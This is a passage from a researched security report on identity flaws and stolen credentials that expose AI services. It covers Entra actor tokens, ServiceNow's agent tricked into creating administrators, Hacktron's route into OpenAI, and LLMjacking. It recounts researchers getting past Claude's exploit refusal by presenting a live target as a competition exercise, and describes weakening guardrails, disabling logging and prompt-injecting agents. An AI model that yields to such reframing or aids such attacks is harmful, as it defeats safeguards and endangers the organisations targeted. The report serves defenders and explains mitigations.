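An attacker who only read the directory would have left no trace in the victim's tenant. Entra did not log when it issued actor tokens, and any such record would have been in the attacker's tenant anyway. The attacker would have created the outer token on their own computer, without contacting Entra. Customers had no access to a log of requests to the Azure AD Graph, although they do for its successor, Microsoft Graph. The attacker could have copied users' personal details, the list of applications and their permissions, the organisation's access policies and recovery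 keys for encrypted laptops.

Changes usually did create an audit entry, but it appeared to show a real Global Administrator making the change. Mollema found that these entries unusually combined the administrator's username with the display name of a Microsoft service such as Exchange. He published a search that defenders can use to find this pattern. It excludes a few operations in which Microsoft's services use actor tokens legitimately.

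According to Mollema, Microsoft found no sign of abuse in its internal records. This is hard for anyone else to check, because customers have no record of data being read. Microsoft's *Azure Entra ID Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability* (2025), the public vulnerability record, lists the flaw as CVE-2025-55241 and gives it the maximum severity score of 10.0. The attack needs no existing privileges and no action by the victim. The US cybersecurity agency CISA added to the record that a proof of concept existed, and listed no active exploitation.

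Mollema reported the flaw on 14 July 2025, and Microsoft had a fix running worldwide on 17 July. On 6 August Microsoft also stopped applications from using credentials stored on service principals to obtain actor tokens for the Azure AD Graph. Customers had nothing to install, because Microsoft runs the service. The vulnerability record became public on 4 September, and Mollema described the flaw publicly on 17 September. By then Microsoft had not disclosed how many of its services still used actor tokens.

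### Titan: a token without a signature

In a simpler case from September 2026, Titan, an internal Microsoft analytics service, did not verify token signatures at all, according to *16-year-old researcher breaks into Microsoft analytics service* (Markovic, 2026). The researcher, who goes by Faav, found the flaw with the help of an automated bug-hunting tool he had built. This was another general identity flaw, and Titan is not an AI platform.

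Titan did check the token's claims, returning one error for the wrong tenant, another for the wrong intended service and a third for an unapproved application. Faav's tool corrected each claim in turn, and Titan accepted the corrections even though the signature had not changed, which suggested that Titan was not checking the signature.

Faav confirmed this with an unsigned token whose header listed the signing algorithm as "none". On 5 September he put "admin" in the username field, and Titan matched it to its administrator account. He could then query 17 databases.

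Faav estimated that they held 17.3 trillion rows, though *How a teenage hacker became “admin” at Microsoft* (BagheeraAltered, 2026) cautions that the total probably includes old and duplicated data. Faav saw employees' email addresses and job titles, and took two one-row samples of Bing search data. Microsoft asked him to stop testing and to provide his IP addresses so it could rule out activity beyond his research, according to *16岁少年用AI发现微软内部API漏洞* (IT之家, 2026). Microsoft locked the endpoint on 9 September, four days after his report, and paid him $5,000.

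There is no report that anyone else used the flaw, and Faav describes the impact as hypothetical. Microsoft had editorial control over his write-up and cut parts of it, so the public version may be incomplete.

A service that checks tokens correctly can still accept a forged one if the forger has the real signing key. This happened in the SolarWinds intrusions, which became public in 2020 and, unlike Mollema's and Faav's findings, were real attacks. LevelBlue describes how the attackers stole a token-signing certificate from a sign-in server and used it to create valid tokens for Microsoft 365.

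| Case | Signature | What the service failed to check | Identity the forger could assume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure AD Graph | Genuine on the actor token, absent from the outer one | That both tokens named the same tenant | Almost any user in almost any tenant |
| Titan | Absent | The signature | Titan's administrator |
| SolarWinds | Valid, made with a stolen key | Nothing | Users of the victim's Microsoft 365 |

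The service operator is responsible for fixing the first two failures, by verifying the signature and comparing the tenants on every request. If a key is stolen, the organisation has to replace it, because the service will otherwise keep accepting every token signed with it.

### What control of the directory gives over AI services

Someone who becomes a Global Administrator through a flaw in Entra could tamper with models the organisation runs on Azure without exploiting a further flaw in the AI platform. Global Administrators can grant themselves rights over the organisation's Azure subscriptions, the accounts that contain its cloud resources. An intruder could use those rights to weaken the content filters, turn off logging or change a deployed agent's instructions. Neither Silverfort nor Mollema reports trying this, but the permissions would allow it, and the platform would treat the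 changes as an administrator's ordinary work.

An intruder could also use a role that attracts less attention, such as AI Administrator, Microsoft's role for managing its AI services. Microsoft's *AI Admin RBAC updates* announced that holders of this role would gain more control over agents and their credentials, and would be able to approve an agent's access to data on behalf of the whole tenant. An intruder who had taken over a Global Administrator's account could create a new account, give it this role and keep using it after the organisation had secured the original account.

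The effect on AI services outside Microsoft depends on how people sign in to them. AWS permissions control who can edit a guardrail on Amazon Bedrock, and a Global Administrator in Entra doesn't automatically have any of them. But if the company's staff sign in to AWS through Entra, the intruder could reset the password of an employee who edits guardrails, replace that employee's second proof of identity, and sign in as them. AWS would then allow the intruder to edit the guardrail, unless an organisation-wide policy blocked even that employee from doing so.

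## ServiceNow and OpenAI: accounts taken over through weak identity checks

ServiceNow is a platform on which companies run IT support and other internal services. Until October 2025, an outsider who knew an administrator's email address could get an AI agent on ServiceNow to create a new administrator account, because the platform accepted the address as proof of who was writing. In July 2026, three researchers got from OpenAI's public help forum to its internal source code through employees' ChatGPT accounts. A weakness in OpenAI's sign-in system let whoever controlled the forum open its users' accounts on other OpenAI products. Neither attack needed a forged directory token like those at Microsoft.

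### How ServiceNow's chat interface identified people

ServiceNow's chatbot, Virtual Agent, matches each message to a topic, a workflow predefined by a developer, such as resetting a password or filing a ticket. Employees can message the chatbot from Slack or Microsoft Teams through the Virtual Agent API. For each outside app, ServiceNow keeps a record, called a provider, of how to authenticate and read that app's messages.

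ServiceNow has to identify both the app that sent a message and the person who wrote it. A provider can identify the app by requiring a fixed secret, which works much like an API key. It can identify the person through automatic linking, in which a script matches the outside user to a ServiceNow account. The user's actions in the chat then run under that account.

Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni found serious mistakes in both steps. They affected a group of providers that ServiceNow had added so that other companies' AI agents could communicate with its own. These providers came with the same unchanging secret for every customer, and they required only an email address to link a sender to an account. Anyone who had the secret and a valid address could therefore write to the chatbot as the owner of that address.

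Automatic linking by email is reasonable if the connecting app, such as Slack, has already verified its user's identity. The secret was supposed to show that a message came from such an app, but it could not, because every customer shared the same one.

Costello considered the risk from these two mistakes alone fairly small. An attacker could write to a company's support staff in an administrator's name and ask them to set up an account for a contractor. But the replies went to a preset address the attacker did not control, so the attacker could not answer any questions.

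### From a chat message to a new administrator

The attack became far more serious once the attacker could reach an AI agent. ServiceNow's separate interface for outside agents required a ServiceNow account. Costello found that this interface rewrote each request in the chatbot's message format and put it in the chatbot's queue. An attacker could write a message in that format and send it directly to the Virtual Agent API, which did not require an account. The message then started the same internal topic, which was designed to run AI agents.

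The topic would run any active agent that the linked user had permission to use, even if no one had deployed it to a chat channel. Customers had generally believed that an agent could not run outside testing without that deployment.

ServiceNow also installed example agents in every customer's system, and one of them, the Record Management AI Agent, could create records in any table. ServiceNow stores user accounts and role assignments as records in tables, so this agent could create administrators. In Costello's test, the attack went as follows:

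1. The attacker sends a message with the shared secret and an administrator's email address, and ServiceNow links the conversation to the administrator's account.
2. The message starts the record agent and asks it to create a user and give that user the administrator role.
3. The agent asks for confirmation before each change. The attacker cannot see these questions, but waits a few seconds each time and sends a message telling the agent to go ahead.
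4. The attacker sets a password for the new account through the ordinary "forgot password" page and signs in.

The attacker also needed the internal identifiers of the agent and the administrator role. Both identifiers came with the product and were the same for every customer, so an attacker could have reused the method against other customers with little change.

ServiceNow's agent ran in a "supervised" mode, in which a person must approve each step. But it sent its approval requests to the conversation that the attacker had started, not to the real administrator, and it accepted the attacker's replies.

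If the attacker impersonates user u, and T is the set of actions that a chat can trigger, the attacker's permissions are

permissions(u) ∩ T

The attacker could perform only the tasks that the chat could trigger, much as a token's scope limited the attacker on Google's Ray clusters. While the chat could trigger only ordinary topics, those tasks were routine, and even an administrator's account was of limited use there. The record agent let the chat create any record. The administrator already had the right to create other administrators, and the agent let someone use that right through a chat message.

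### Why multi-factor sign-in did not help

Multi-factor authentication (MFA) requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, when a user signs in. The attacker in Costello's test never signed in as the administrator, so a company that required MFA at every sign-in was still exposed. ServiceNow assigned the administrator's identity while processing a chat message, and the new providers used a basic form of linking that required no second factor.

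Single sign-on (SSO) failed to help for the same reason. With SSO, employees sign in once at a central service, which confirms their identity to the other services they use. Making SSO compulsory might block the last step, because the central service would have no record of the attacker's new account. But Costello argues that an attacker could get around this by telling the agent to switch direct sign-in back on, or to create a new interface to the data that needs no sign-in. Costello does not report testing either variation, but they are good reasons not to rely on a control that applies only after the agent has acted.

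### The fix, and who had to install it

Costello reported the flaw on 23 October 2025. A week later ServiceNow replaced the shared secret, removed the record agent and emailed its customers. The public vulnerability record listed the flaw in January 2026 as CVE-2025-12420. ServiceNow's entry (MITRE, 2026) rates its severity at 9.3 out of 10 because an attacker needed no account and the victim did not have to do anything.

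AppOmni lists two affected components:

| Component | Affected versions | First fixed versions |
|---|---|---|
| Now Assist AI Agents | 5.0.24 to 5.1.17, and 5.2.0 to 5.2.18 | 5.1.18 and 5.2.19 |
| Virtual Agent API | Up to 3.15.1, and 4.0.0 to 4.0.3 | 3.15.2 and 4.0.4 |

MITRE's record lists Now Assist AI Agents as affected starting with version 5.0.26. Customers with older versions should use AppOmni's wider range.

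TechRadar's *ServiceNow patches critical security flaw which could allow user impersonation* quotes ServiceNow's advisory as stating that the October update went to "the majority of hosted instances". According to MITRE's record, ServiceNow provided updates separately to customers who run their own systems and to hosted customers with "unique configurations". AppOmni wrote that customers whose systems ServiceNow hosts did not need to do anything. That is probably true for most of them, but a hosted customer with an unusual setup should check its version numbers.

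ServiceNow said it knew of no attacks on customers' systems through this flaw, according to Red Hot Cyber. The US agency CISA also recorded no exploitation when it assessed the flaw in January 2026.

AppOmni named the flaw BodySnatcher and calls it the most severe AI-driven vulnerability found so far. The company offers no ranking to support that claim, and it sells a product that protects ServiceNow's agents. Its usage figure is more informative, with nearly half of its Fortune 100 customers using the two affected applications.

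ServiceNow's entry classifies the weakness as running with unnecessary privileges, which describes the agent well but leaves out the account linking. Removing the record agent blocked the route that Costello had demonstrated, but customers can build equally powerful agents, and their own providers may link accounts by email alone. The month after the fix, AppOmni described another weakness in ServiceNow's default settings. The Hacker News reports that an attacker could use prompt injection, which means planting instructions in text that a model will read, to make one agent recruit a more powerful one.

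### From OpenAI's forum to employees' accounts

OpenAI's help forum, where customers discuss its products, runs on the open-source program Discourse, and visitors can log in with their OpenAI accounts. Harsh Jaiswal, Mohan Pedhapati and Rahul Maini, of the security startup Hacktron, suspected that someone who controlled the forum could use this login to get into other OpenAI services. *Hacking OpenAI*, which they published under their online names (rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob, 2026), describes how they tested the idea.

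They first needed control of the forum, which they gained through its handling of images. When someone uploads a picture in HEIF, a format that iPhones use, Discourse converts it with a program that uses a software library called libheif. The forum's copy of libheif had a flaw that let a specially made image overwrite memory outside the space reserved for it, which an attacker could use to run code on the forum's server.

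The developers of libheif had corrected the faulty code the year before, but they had not described the correction as a security fix. Nobody had added it to the older version that Debian, the forum's operating system, still supplied. Organisations often decide what to patch from lists of announced vulnerabilities, and this one would not have been on them.

The researchers then used a weakness in OpenAI's own sign-in system. According to *Claude Didn't Hack OpenAI. OpenAI's OpSec Did*, a commentary by Trent (2026), an attacker could turn the login issued for the forum into sessions on ChatGPT and Codex (OpenAI's coding agent). This exposed anyone who had logged in to the forum, including OpenAI's employees, and did not require them to click on anything.

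Discourse was responsible for the image flaw on its servers but not for this weakness. According to Trent, any other service that used the same sign-in could have been the starting point. Deutscher (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI's GitHub repository using Claude* that the sign-in system also controls employees' access to sensitive internal systems.

A forum needs to know who its visitors are, but it does not need to act as them elsewhere. If OpenAI had limited the scope of the forum's logins and its other products had checked that scope, an intruder on the forum's server could still have read and altered the forum, but could not have used those logins to get into users' ChatGPT accounts.

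### Proving access to the source code

Some OpenAI employees had connected their ChatGPT and Codex accounts to GitHub, a service for storing and reviewing source code. The researchers could reach OpenAI's main internal repository through one employee's Codex. Deutscher cites *Wall Street Journal* sources who say this repository contains the company's "algorithmic secrets".

To prove this without reading anything confidential, the researchers had Codex open a pull request, a proposed change that other developers can review before accepting. Trent reports that the pull request affected only a README file, the introductory text that accompanies code. The researchers later removed the link to the pull request from their report at OpenAI's request.

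They did all of this on one day:

| 25 July 2026 (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 05:00–06:00 | The researchers gain control of the forum |
| 08:00–10:00 | They submit a report to OpenAI's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding flaws |
| 13:30–15:30 | They enter employees' accounts, open the pull request, add this to their report and stop testing |
| 22:49 | OpenAI confirms that it has fixed its side |

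(Deutscher's article dates the events to June, but Hacktron's timeline puts them in July.)

The researchers entered the employees' accounts several hours after they first reported the problem. This gave OpenAI firm evidence that a flaw in a public forum exposed its source code, which the company might otherwise have doubted or treated as less urgent. The accounts belonged to real people, though, and the researchers do not mention asking for their consent. OpenAI later pointed out that its bounty rules had explicitly excluded testing the forum. The researchers limited the harm by making one harmless change and contacting people they knew at OpenAI directly, but a company might reasonably have wanted to decide for itself whether entering the accounts was necessary.

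### What the AI models did, and what they cost

The researchers used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for much of the work on the image flaw. On 23 July they gave Claude Opus 4.8 a copy of the forum software and asked it to inspect libheif. It found that the copy lacked some security fixes. According to Trent, it could also write a working attack, but only with address randomisation switched off. Address randomisation is a common protection that places a program's data at unpredictable memory locations so that an attacker does not know where to write.

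Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on the evening of 24 July, and the researchers gave it the same problem. In about three hours it produced a working attack, which they then adapted to the forum's type of processor. Collins (2026), in *White hat hackers breach OpenAI using Anthropic's Claude in under 72 hours*, also presents the new model as the turning point.

SecurityWeek's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Nears Mythos 5 on Finding Bugs* reported that in Anthropic's own tests, Opus 5 came close to the more capable Mythos 5 at finding flaws but was well behind at turning them into attacks. SecurityWeek also reported that Anthropic had blocked Opus 5 from generating exploits. The researchers ran into a refusal when the target was a live system, but Trent writes that they got around it by making the target look like a security competition exercise. A safeguard that depends on how the user presents the target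 will be hard to enforce against someone willing to misrepresent it.

The researchers made the other important decisions themselves. They chose OpenAI, saw that the forum might lead to other services and found the weakness in the sign-in system. Trent concludes from this that OpenAI's identity design was the real failure, which seems right for the step from the forum to the source code. But the researchers had to control the forum before they could test the sign-in weakness as they did, and Claude helped them gain that control much more quickly.

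The AI was also cheap. According to Trent, Hacktron spent less than $3,000 on model use, excluding the researchers' time, for its whole investigation of libheif, which also covered Slack, Meta and GitHub's software for companies. The part spent on OpenAI must have been smaller. Hacktron sent thousands of malformed images and crashed image-processing programs, and it reported that only Shopify had noticed. A company with an alert for repeated crashes like these could have detected the attempt before it succeeded.

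### How OpenAI and Discourse responded

OpenAI confirmed its fix about 14 hours after the first report, but Hacktron's timeline does not describe what the company changed. On 1 September OpenAI paid the researchers $6,500. It said the award was for the weakness in its own systems, not for their actions against the forum.

Discourse received its own report on 25 July and had a fix ready two days later. It also moved image processing into a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what malicious code can reach. Discourse has updated the forums it hosts. Organisations that run their own copy need to rebuild the installation, because updating through the web interface may leave the old library in place.

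Trent considers $6,500 very little for a way into OpenAI's source code, since a criminal buyer might have paid far more. In November OpenAI raised its maximum bounty to $172,000 including bonuses (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). That sum is for exceptional critical findings, and it is unclear whether an attack that began on an excluded system would qualify.

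OpenAI also hired outside help to test its defences. In *Preparing our next security sprint to harden OpenAI*, published on 2 November, it announced that researchers from the security company Cathedral would do this using OpenAI's models. Four days later it announced a similar arrangement with Hacktron, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Teams With Hacktron to Test Connections to Third-Party Services* (2026). Hacktron will test the security of OpenAI's connections to other companies' services, which included the forum.

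### How connected agents make an account more valuable

A ChatGPT account with no connections gives an intruder one person's conversations, files and settings. Those may be sensitive, but the damage has a limit. Once the owner connects other services, the intruder can use them as well. For an account a with a set of connected services C(a), the intruder's reach is

permissions(a) ∪ ⋃ granted(a, c), taken over every c in C(a)

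where granted(a, c) is what the owner has allowed the AI service to do in service c. Hacktron's researchers name GitHub, Slack and email as services they might have reached in this way. They demonstrated access only to GitHub.

The ServiceNow attack stayed within one platform. The agent did not expand the administrator's permissions, but it let the attacker use them through a channel that had previously offered only routine tasks. To estimate how much damage a stolen account could do, a security team therefore has to check which agents the account can run, what those agents can do, and which services are connected to the account.

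In both attacks, the agents took instructions from someone mistaken for the account's real owner. Because the owner did have the rights the agents used, neither attack was a confused deputy of the kind Hardy described.

An attacker can also target the connection between Codex and GitHub. In March 2026, researchers at the security company BeyondTrust described a flaw in Codex that exposed its GitHub tokens. When a developer gives Codex a task, it copies the repository into a temporary environment and uses a short-lived token to identify itself to GitHub (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI Codex vulnerability enabled GitHub token theft via command injection, report finds*, 2026). An attacker could hide commands in a branch, a parallel version of the code. If Codex worked on that branch, it could run the commands and reveal the token.

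OpenAI gave that flaw its most urgent rating. It released a first fix within a week of the report in December 2025 and made further improvements by late January, according to ThaiCERT's *Critical Vulnerability in OpenAI Codex Could Allow GitHub Token Theft* (2026). Because the token expires quickly, a thief who copies it can use it only briefly. This protects much less against an intruder who controls the employee's Codex session, because Codex can presumably obtain a new token for each task.

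### Checks that would have broken each chain

A stronger check when ServiceNow linked a sender to an account would have stopped the attack at its first step. AppOmni recommends requiring MFA at this point, preferably with an authenticator app, because criminals can intercept codes sent by text message. With MFA, the attacker would have needed the administrator's phone as well as the email address. Administrators who change the linking setting also have to make sure that the linking script carries out the second check and refuses the link if it fails. If ServiceNow had given each customer a different secret, an attacker could not have used one secret everywhere, but anyone who stole a customer's secret could still have impersonated that customer's staff.

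OpenAI's other products, such as ChatGPT and Codex, should apply an equivalent check by refusing a login issued for the forum and making the user sign in again. Trent also recommends keeping community accounts separate from the identities that employees use for work. Employees could then answer questions on the forum without putting the source code at risk, although some would probably find a second account a nuisance.

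Narrower agent permissions would have helped ServiceNow's customers more than OpenAI. An agent that creates support tickets needs to write only to the ticket table. If it had been limited to that, the attacker could have filed false tickets but could not have created an administrator. AppOmni advises companies to review each agent before anyone can use it, and to switch off agents that nobody has used for 90 days, because an active agent could run even if no one had deployed it. A coding agent is harder to restrict because it has to read code to be useful, and OpenAI keeps a large amount of code in a single repository. OpenAI could limit the agent to certain folders or block it from proposing changes, but an intruder could still steal any code the agent was able to read.

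Requiring fresh approval for sensitive actions could have stopped both attacks at a late stage, provided the intruder could not answer the request. If ServiceNow had sent a notification to the administrator's phone with the new account's name and intended role, the attacker could not have approved it blindly. OpenAI could require employees to confirm with a physical security key before a new session uses their GitHub connection. People would soon approve requests without reading them if they had to confirm every action, so it makes more sense to ask only when someone creates an administrator, changes a role or first uses a connection from a new session.

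## Storm-2139 and an AWS intrusion: stolen credentials in criminal use

Criminals who break into AI accounts usually seem to want free use of expensive models, and a copied key is often enough for that. In December 2024 Microsoft sued a group it calls Storm-2139 for using customers' stolen credentials to sell access to its Azure OpenAI Service. An intruder who broke into an AWS account in November 2025 also used the victim's models, but first took eight minutes to become an administrator. Besides running up the victim's bill, an administrator can weaken guardrails and turn off logging.

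### Selling access to Azure OpenAI

Azure OpenAI Service lets companies run OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud, with filters against harmful content. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI*, members of Storm-2139 collected customers' credentials from public sources, used them to access accounts with AI services, and resold the access. They also gave buyers detailed instructions for making harmful content, including nonconsensual sexual images of celebrities.

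Microsoft divides the people involved into three groups:

- Creators developed the tools that made the abuse possible.
- Providers modified the tools and supplied them to users, often at several price levels.
- Users made the images and other content.

Microsoft did not say how many customers' credentials the group used or what this cost them. One email to Microsoft's lawyers described a relay server with more than 3,500 users. Several such emails came from suspected members trying to blame each other, so the number is weak evidence.

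Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in federal court in Virginia, and the court let the company seize a website the group relied on. After the court unsealed the filings in January 2025, people on the group's channels speculated about who the defendants were, and some posted personal details of Microsoft's lawyers.

In February 2025 Microsoft amended its complaint to name four people: Arian Yadegarnia of Iran, Alan Krysiak of the United Kingdom, Ricky Yuen of Hong Kong and Phát Phùng Tấn of Vietnam. The claims against them were allegations in a civil case. Microsoft had also identified two people in the United States but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations. It was preparing to refer the matter to law enforcement in the US and abroad.

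Seizing the website took away the group's means of selling access, but anyone else who had copied the credentials could keep using them until the customer or Microsoft cancelled them.

### What "altered capabilities" meant

Microsoft writes that the group "altered the capabilities of these services" before reselling them. This could mean that the group changed the filter settings in customers' accounts, or that its tools got requests past unchanged filters.

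The rest of the statement points to the second meaning. It describes the tools as designed to bypass guardrails and does not mention a changed setting in any customer's account. It also does not describe the stolen credentials' permissions, so it is unclear whether the group could have changed the filters.

A customer would have to respond differently in each case. If the group only evaded the filters, the customer's settings would look normal, and the evidence would be in its usage records and bills. Cancelling the credentials would end the abuse. If someone had weakened the filters, the customer's own staff and users would have lost their protection too, and cancelling the credentials would not restore it.

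### What hijacked models cost

Security companies call this kind of theft LLMjacking, after the large language models (LLMs) behind chatbots. Sysdig, the security company that coined the term in 2024, applies it to any unauthorised use of cloud-hosted models through stolen credentials or exposed access points.

The first LLMjackers used models the victim had already activated. CyberInsider reported that they began to activate models themselves later in 2024. Sysdig put the potential cost at more than $100,000 a day with the most expensive models.

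Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), published on 2 November, has since reported bills of that size in incidents handled by Mandiant, Google's incident response team. The Hacker News' *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million* (2026) quotes the main figures. Fraudulent charges exceeded $100,000 in a single day in some incidents, and reached $1 million at some organisations before anyone revoked the access. These are the most expensive cases, so they do not indicate a typical loss.

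The charges can build up quickly. Sugue (2026), in *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills*, reports from the same research that one case involved more than 500,000 model calls in under eight hours. At that rate, at least 17 calls a second on average, a company that checks its cloud bill once a day could notice too late.

Many thieves sell the access instead of using it themselves. Google describes "LLM Mixers", services that pool stolen keys and pass paying customers' requests through them. One such service left a single victim with almost $1 million in model costs while charging its customers about $60 a month for unlimited use. At that price, it would have needed roughly 16,000 monthly subscriptions to match the victim's bill.

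Okta, which sells identity protection, described smaller victims in a September 2026 study. A software architect received a bill for $25,000, and an organisation that tests AI lost $600,000 in AI credits through one stolen API key.

Companies that don't use AI can also become victims. David (2026) reports in *LLMjacking* that in several of Google's cases, attackers switched on services such as Bedrock or the Gemini API in accounts that had never used them.

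### How thieves find keys that work

Attackers search public code for keys and test the ones they find. David describes a group that used each key to request the shortest possible reply. The requests cost almost nothing, and the victim's detection tools missed them.

Criminals have built tools that test stolen AWS keys for access to Bedrock, and *Beyond valid credentials* (McCloskey, 2026) examines several of them. Two identify the account a key belongs to, then list the available models and try to call some of them. McCloskey, who works for the monitoring company Datadog, also found a criminal platform that stores and exports Bedrock credentials separately from other AWS credentials. That finding comes from the visible code of the platform's web pages, so it shows what the platform was built to handle but not how many working keys it held.

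Other attackers look for AI servers left open to the internet. Researchers at Pillar Security recorded 35,000 attack sessions on decoy servers they had set up between December 2025 and January 2026, according to Techzine. The researchers linked the activity to a supply chain in which different parties found servers, checked them and sold the access. Because the sessions targeted decoys, the count is a better measure of interest in such servers than of theft.

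### From a key in a public bucket to administrator

In *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes*, Brucato and Clark (2026) of Sysdig used the victim's AWS activity records to reconstruct an intrusion that took place on 28 November 2025. The intruder became an administrator through AWS Lambda, which runs a customer's small programs, called functions, on demand. Each function runs under a role.

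1. The intruder found a user's access keys, which are long-lived credentials for programs, in public storage buckets. The buckets held documents for an AI model to search, and their names followed the conventions of common AI tools. The intruder had been looking for such names.
2. The keys' owner could read most of the account, change Lambda functions and make limited use of Bedrock. The victim had probably created this user to automate Bedrock tasks.
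3. The intruder replaced the code of an existing function whose role had administrator rights. The new code created a fresh access key for another user and returned it in the function's output.
4. The first user chosen had "admin" in its name but no administrator rights. The intruder revised the code and got a key for a real administrator.
5. With that key, the intruder created a new administrator account 11 minutes after finding the first credentials.

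The first four steps took eight minutes. For a user u who can change and run functions, the permissions within reach are

permissions(u) ∪ ⋃ permissions(role(f)), taken over every function f that u can change and run

The AWS intruder used a method with the same structure as XM Cyber's Agent Engine path on Google's platform, but against a real victim. Brucato and Clark describe the method as known and documented. It did not depend on a software flaw, so Amazon had nothing to patch. The victim could have blocked it by giving the function a weaker role or the user fewer rights over functions.

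The account is inconsistent about which roles the intruder obtained. The main text describes failed attempts to assume roles named "sysadmin" and "netadmin" before the intruder turned to Lambda. The timeline and a list of role attempts show that the intruder obtained both roles at about six minutes and failed only with roles named "admin" and "Administrator". The account does not specify how much power "sysadmin" and "netadmin" had, but the intruder evidently still needed the Lambda function to become an administrator.

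### Nineteen identities, or eleven

Brucato and Clark count 19 identities in the attack, made up of five users and 14 sessions under six roles. AWS treats each session as a separate identity, but there were only 11 distinct roles and users. The intruder took over four existing users by creating new access keys for them, and the fifth user was the new administrator.

Even with 11, the intruder could have continued as another user if the victim had disabled one. The intruder also changed IP addresses with each request, which made it harder to connect the activity to one person.

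The victim's account belonged to a larger organisation, and the intruder tried to enter other accounts in it through an administrator role that AWS creates by default. The attempt on the management account failed because that account does not have the role. Brucato and Clark do not report that the intruder entered any other account.

### What the administrator did with Bedrock

The intruder checked whether the victim logged the contents of model conversations and found that this logging was already off. If it had been on, an administrator could normally have turned it off, unless an organisation-wide policy prevented it.

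Over the next hour the intruder made 13 calls on Bedrock, trying nine models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Meta, Amazon and Cohere. Some of Anthropic's models required the intruder to accept an agreement in the victim's name. AWS recorded the calls and which models they used, but without conversation logging the victim would not have had the prompts or replies.

Thirteen calls are far too few to produce bills like those in Google's report. The intruder seems to have been testing what worked and preparing for later use. A file left in one of the victim's buckets contained plans for a function that would give Bedrock credentials to anyone who visited a public web address. The intruder had not deployed it before losing access, just under two hours after the attack began.

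The intruder also looked for AI agents and for the document collections that Bedrock models can search, but the victim had neither on Bedrock. In an account with them, an administrator could have rewritten an agent's instructions or altered the documents. Brucato and Clark report no change to a guardrail, a logging rule or a system prompt.

As well as going after models, the intruder collected stored secrets, source code, internal files and activity logs. They also read the results of Access Analyzer, Amazon's tool for showing who can reach which resources. These results can reveal risky permissions that a security team has not yet fixed, which makes them as useful to an intruder as to the team.

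The intruder then tried five times to rent a very large machine for AI work and failed because AWS had none available. The intruder did start a smaller one, at $32.77 an hour, but shut it down after five minutes. Brucato and Clark could not tell whether the intruder planned to train a model or sell the computing power.

### Did AI assist the attack?

Brucato and Clark think the intruder used language models throughout the attack to explore the account, write code and make decisions. Their evidence includes the speed of the work and the code's careful comments and error handling. The intruder also tried to access AWS account numbers, such as 123456789012, that did not belong to the victim's organisation. One script pointed to a GitHub repository of Anthropic training code that does not exist.

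The speed proves little by itself, because an experienced attacker can prepare scripts in advance. The account number is a common placeholder in Amazon's documentation, so a person could have copied it along with sample code. The nonexistent GitHub address is stronger evidence of AI use, because language models often invent plausible addresses and a person writing a script would have little reason to.

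AI therefore probably wrote at least some of the code. The evidence that it made decisions during the attack is weaker. One session was named "claude-session", but the intruder could choose any name. The code comments were in Serbian, which Brucato and Clark take as a hint of the intruder's origin, but if a model wrote them, they may simply reflect the language of the intruder's instructions.

### How stolen session tokens bypass multi-factor sign-in

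The AWS intruder started with a key that somebody had left in public. Malware can also take credentials from an employee's own computer, including the session tokens that keep the employee signed in. Such malware is called an infostealer. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* gives the example of a game download with an infostealer hidden inside. A copied session token works as follows:

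1. The employee signs in with a password and passes the multi-factor check.
2. The service gives the browser a session token, so that the employee does not have to sign in again for every page.
3. The infostealer copies the token from the browser's storage.
4. The thief presents the copy from another computer, and the service accepts it without asking for a password or a second proof of identity.

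The token shows the service that the employee passed the multi-factor check. Like any bearer token, it works just as well for someone who steals it, unless the service ties it to a device or monitors for suspicious changes.

For its September study, Okta searched a collection of stolen data that criminals had released for free on the messaging service Telegram on 2 August 2026. The data came from 5,871 infected machines in 162 countries. These are the results for four large providers:

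| Provider | Different tokens | Unexpired on 2 August | Machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 9,829 | 9,213 | 4,144 |
| Microsoft | 2,491 | 1,763 | 1,753 |
| Anthropic | 561 | 164 | 404 |
| Amazon | 349 | 254 | 245 |

Okta's conclusion that most of the machines held AI-related session tokens is true only if Google's sign-in tokens count, and these also open services such as Gmail. Amazon's figures include its shop. The Anthropic figure, about 7% of the machines, is easier to interpret.

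OpenAI is missing from the table because Okta counted its tokens separately. Most of the 2,937 encrypted sign-in tokens in the data came from OpenAI. A thief can't read an encrypted token but may still be able to use a copy until it expires. The data also contained 24 still-valid API keys for Google Gemini, OpenAI and two other AI services.

Okta does not report trying to sign in with any of the session tokens, so the number of unexpired tokens is an upper limit on how many a thief could have used. An unexpired token might have failed because the employer had ended the session after discovering the infection, or because the service accepted connections only from the company's network.

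Some thieves get session tokens without malware. The Hacker News describes a group, which Google calls UNC6993, that set up a page claiming to let visitors join a community of AI users. The group sent visitors from the page to the real AI service and persuaded them to paste back data containing their active token. As with an infostealer, the victims had already passed the multi-factor check.

### Theft of model use and theft of administrator rights

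Someone who only wants to run a model needs an identity with permission to call it. In many of these cases, the stolen key or session already had that permission, so the thief did not need to escalate privileges.

In other cases, the victim had given a key far too many permissions. *AWSの漏洩したアクセスキーを悪用しAmazon Bedrockを不正利用 AIモデル料金を被害者負担にする「LLMjacking」* (三村, 2026) describes an incident that the security research team FortiGuard Labs investigated. The attacker used a leaked long-lived AWS key, which already had administrator rights, to run paid models on Bedrock.

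| Case | What the attacker started with | Did the attacker gain further permissions? |
|---|---|---|
| Storm-2139 | Customers' credentials from public sources | Microsoft does not report it |
| FortiGuard case | An AWS key with administrator rights | No need |
| UNC6993, in one intrusion | A misconfigured service account key | Yes, access to an AI service |
| AWS intrusion of November 2025 | A user who could change Lambda functions | Yes, administrator rights |

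The attacker in the FortiGuard case reportedly used the access only to run models, but the same key could presumably have changed guardrails and logging rules. Even when a large bill is the only visible damage, a security team therefore has to check what else the stolen identity was allowed to do and whether anyone changed a setting while the attacker had access.

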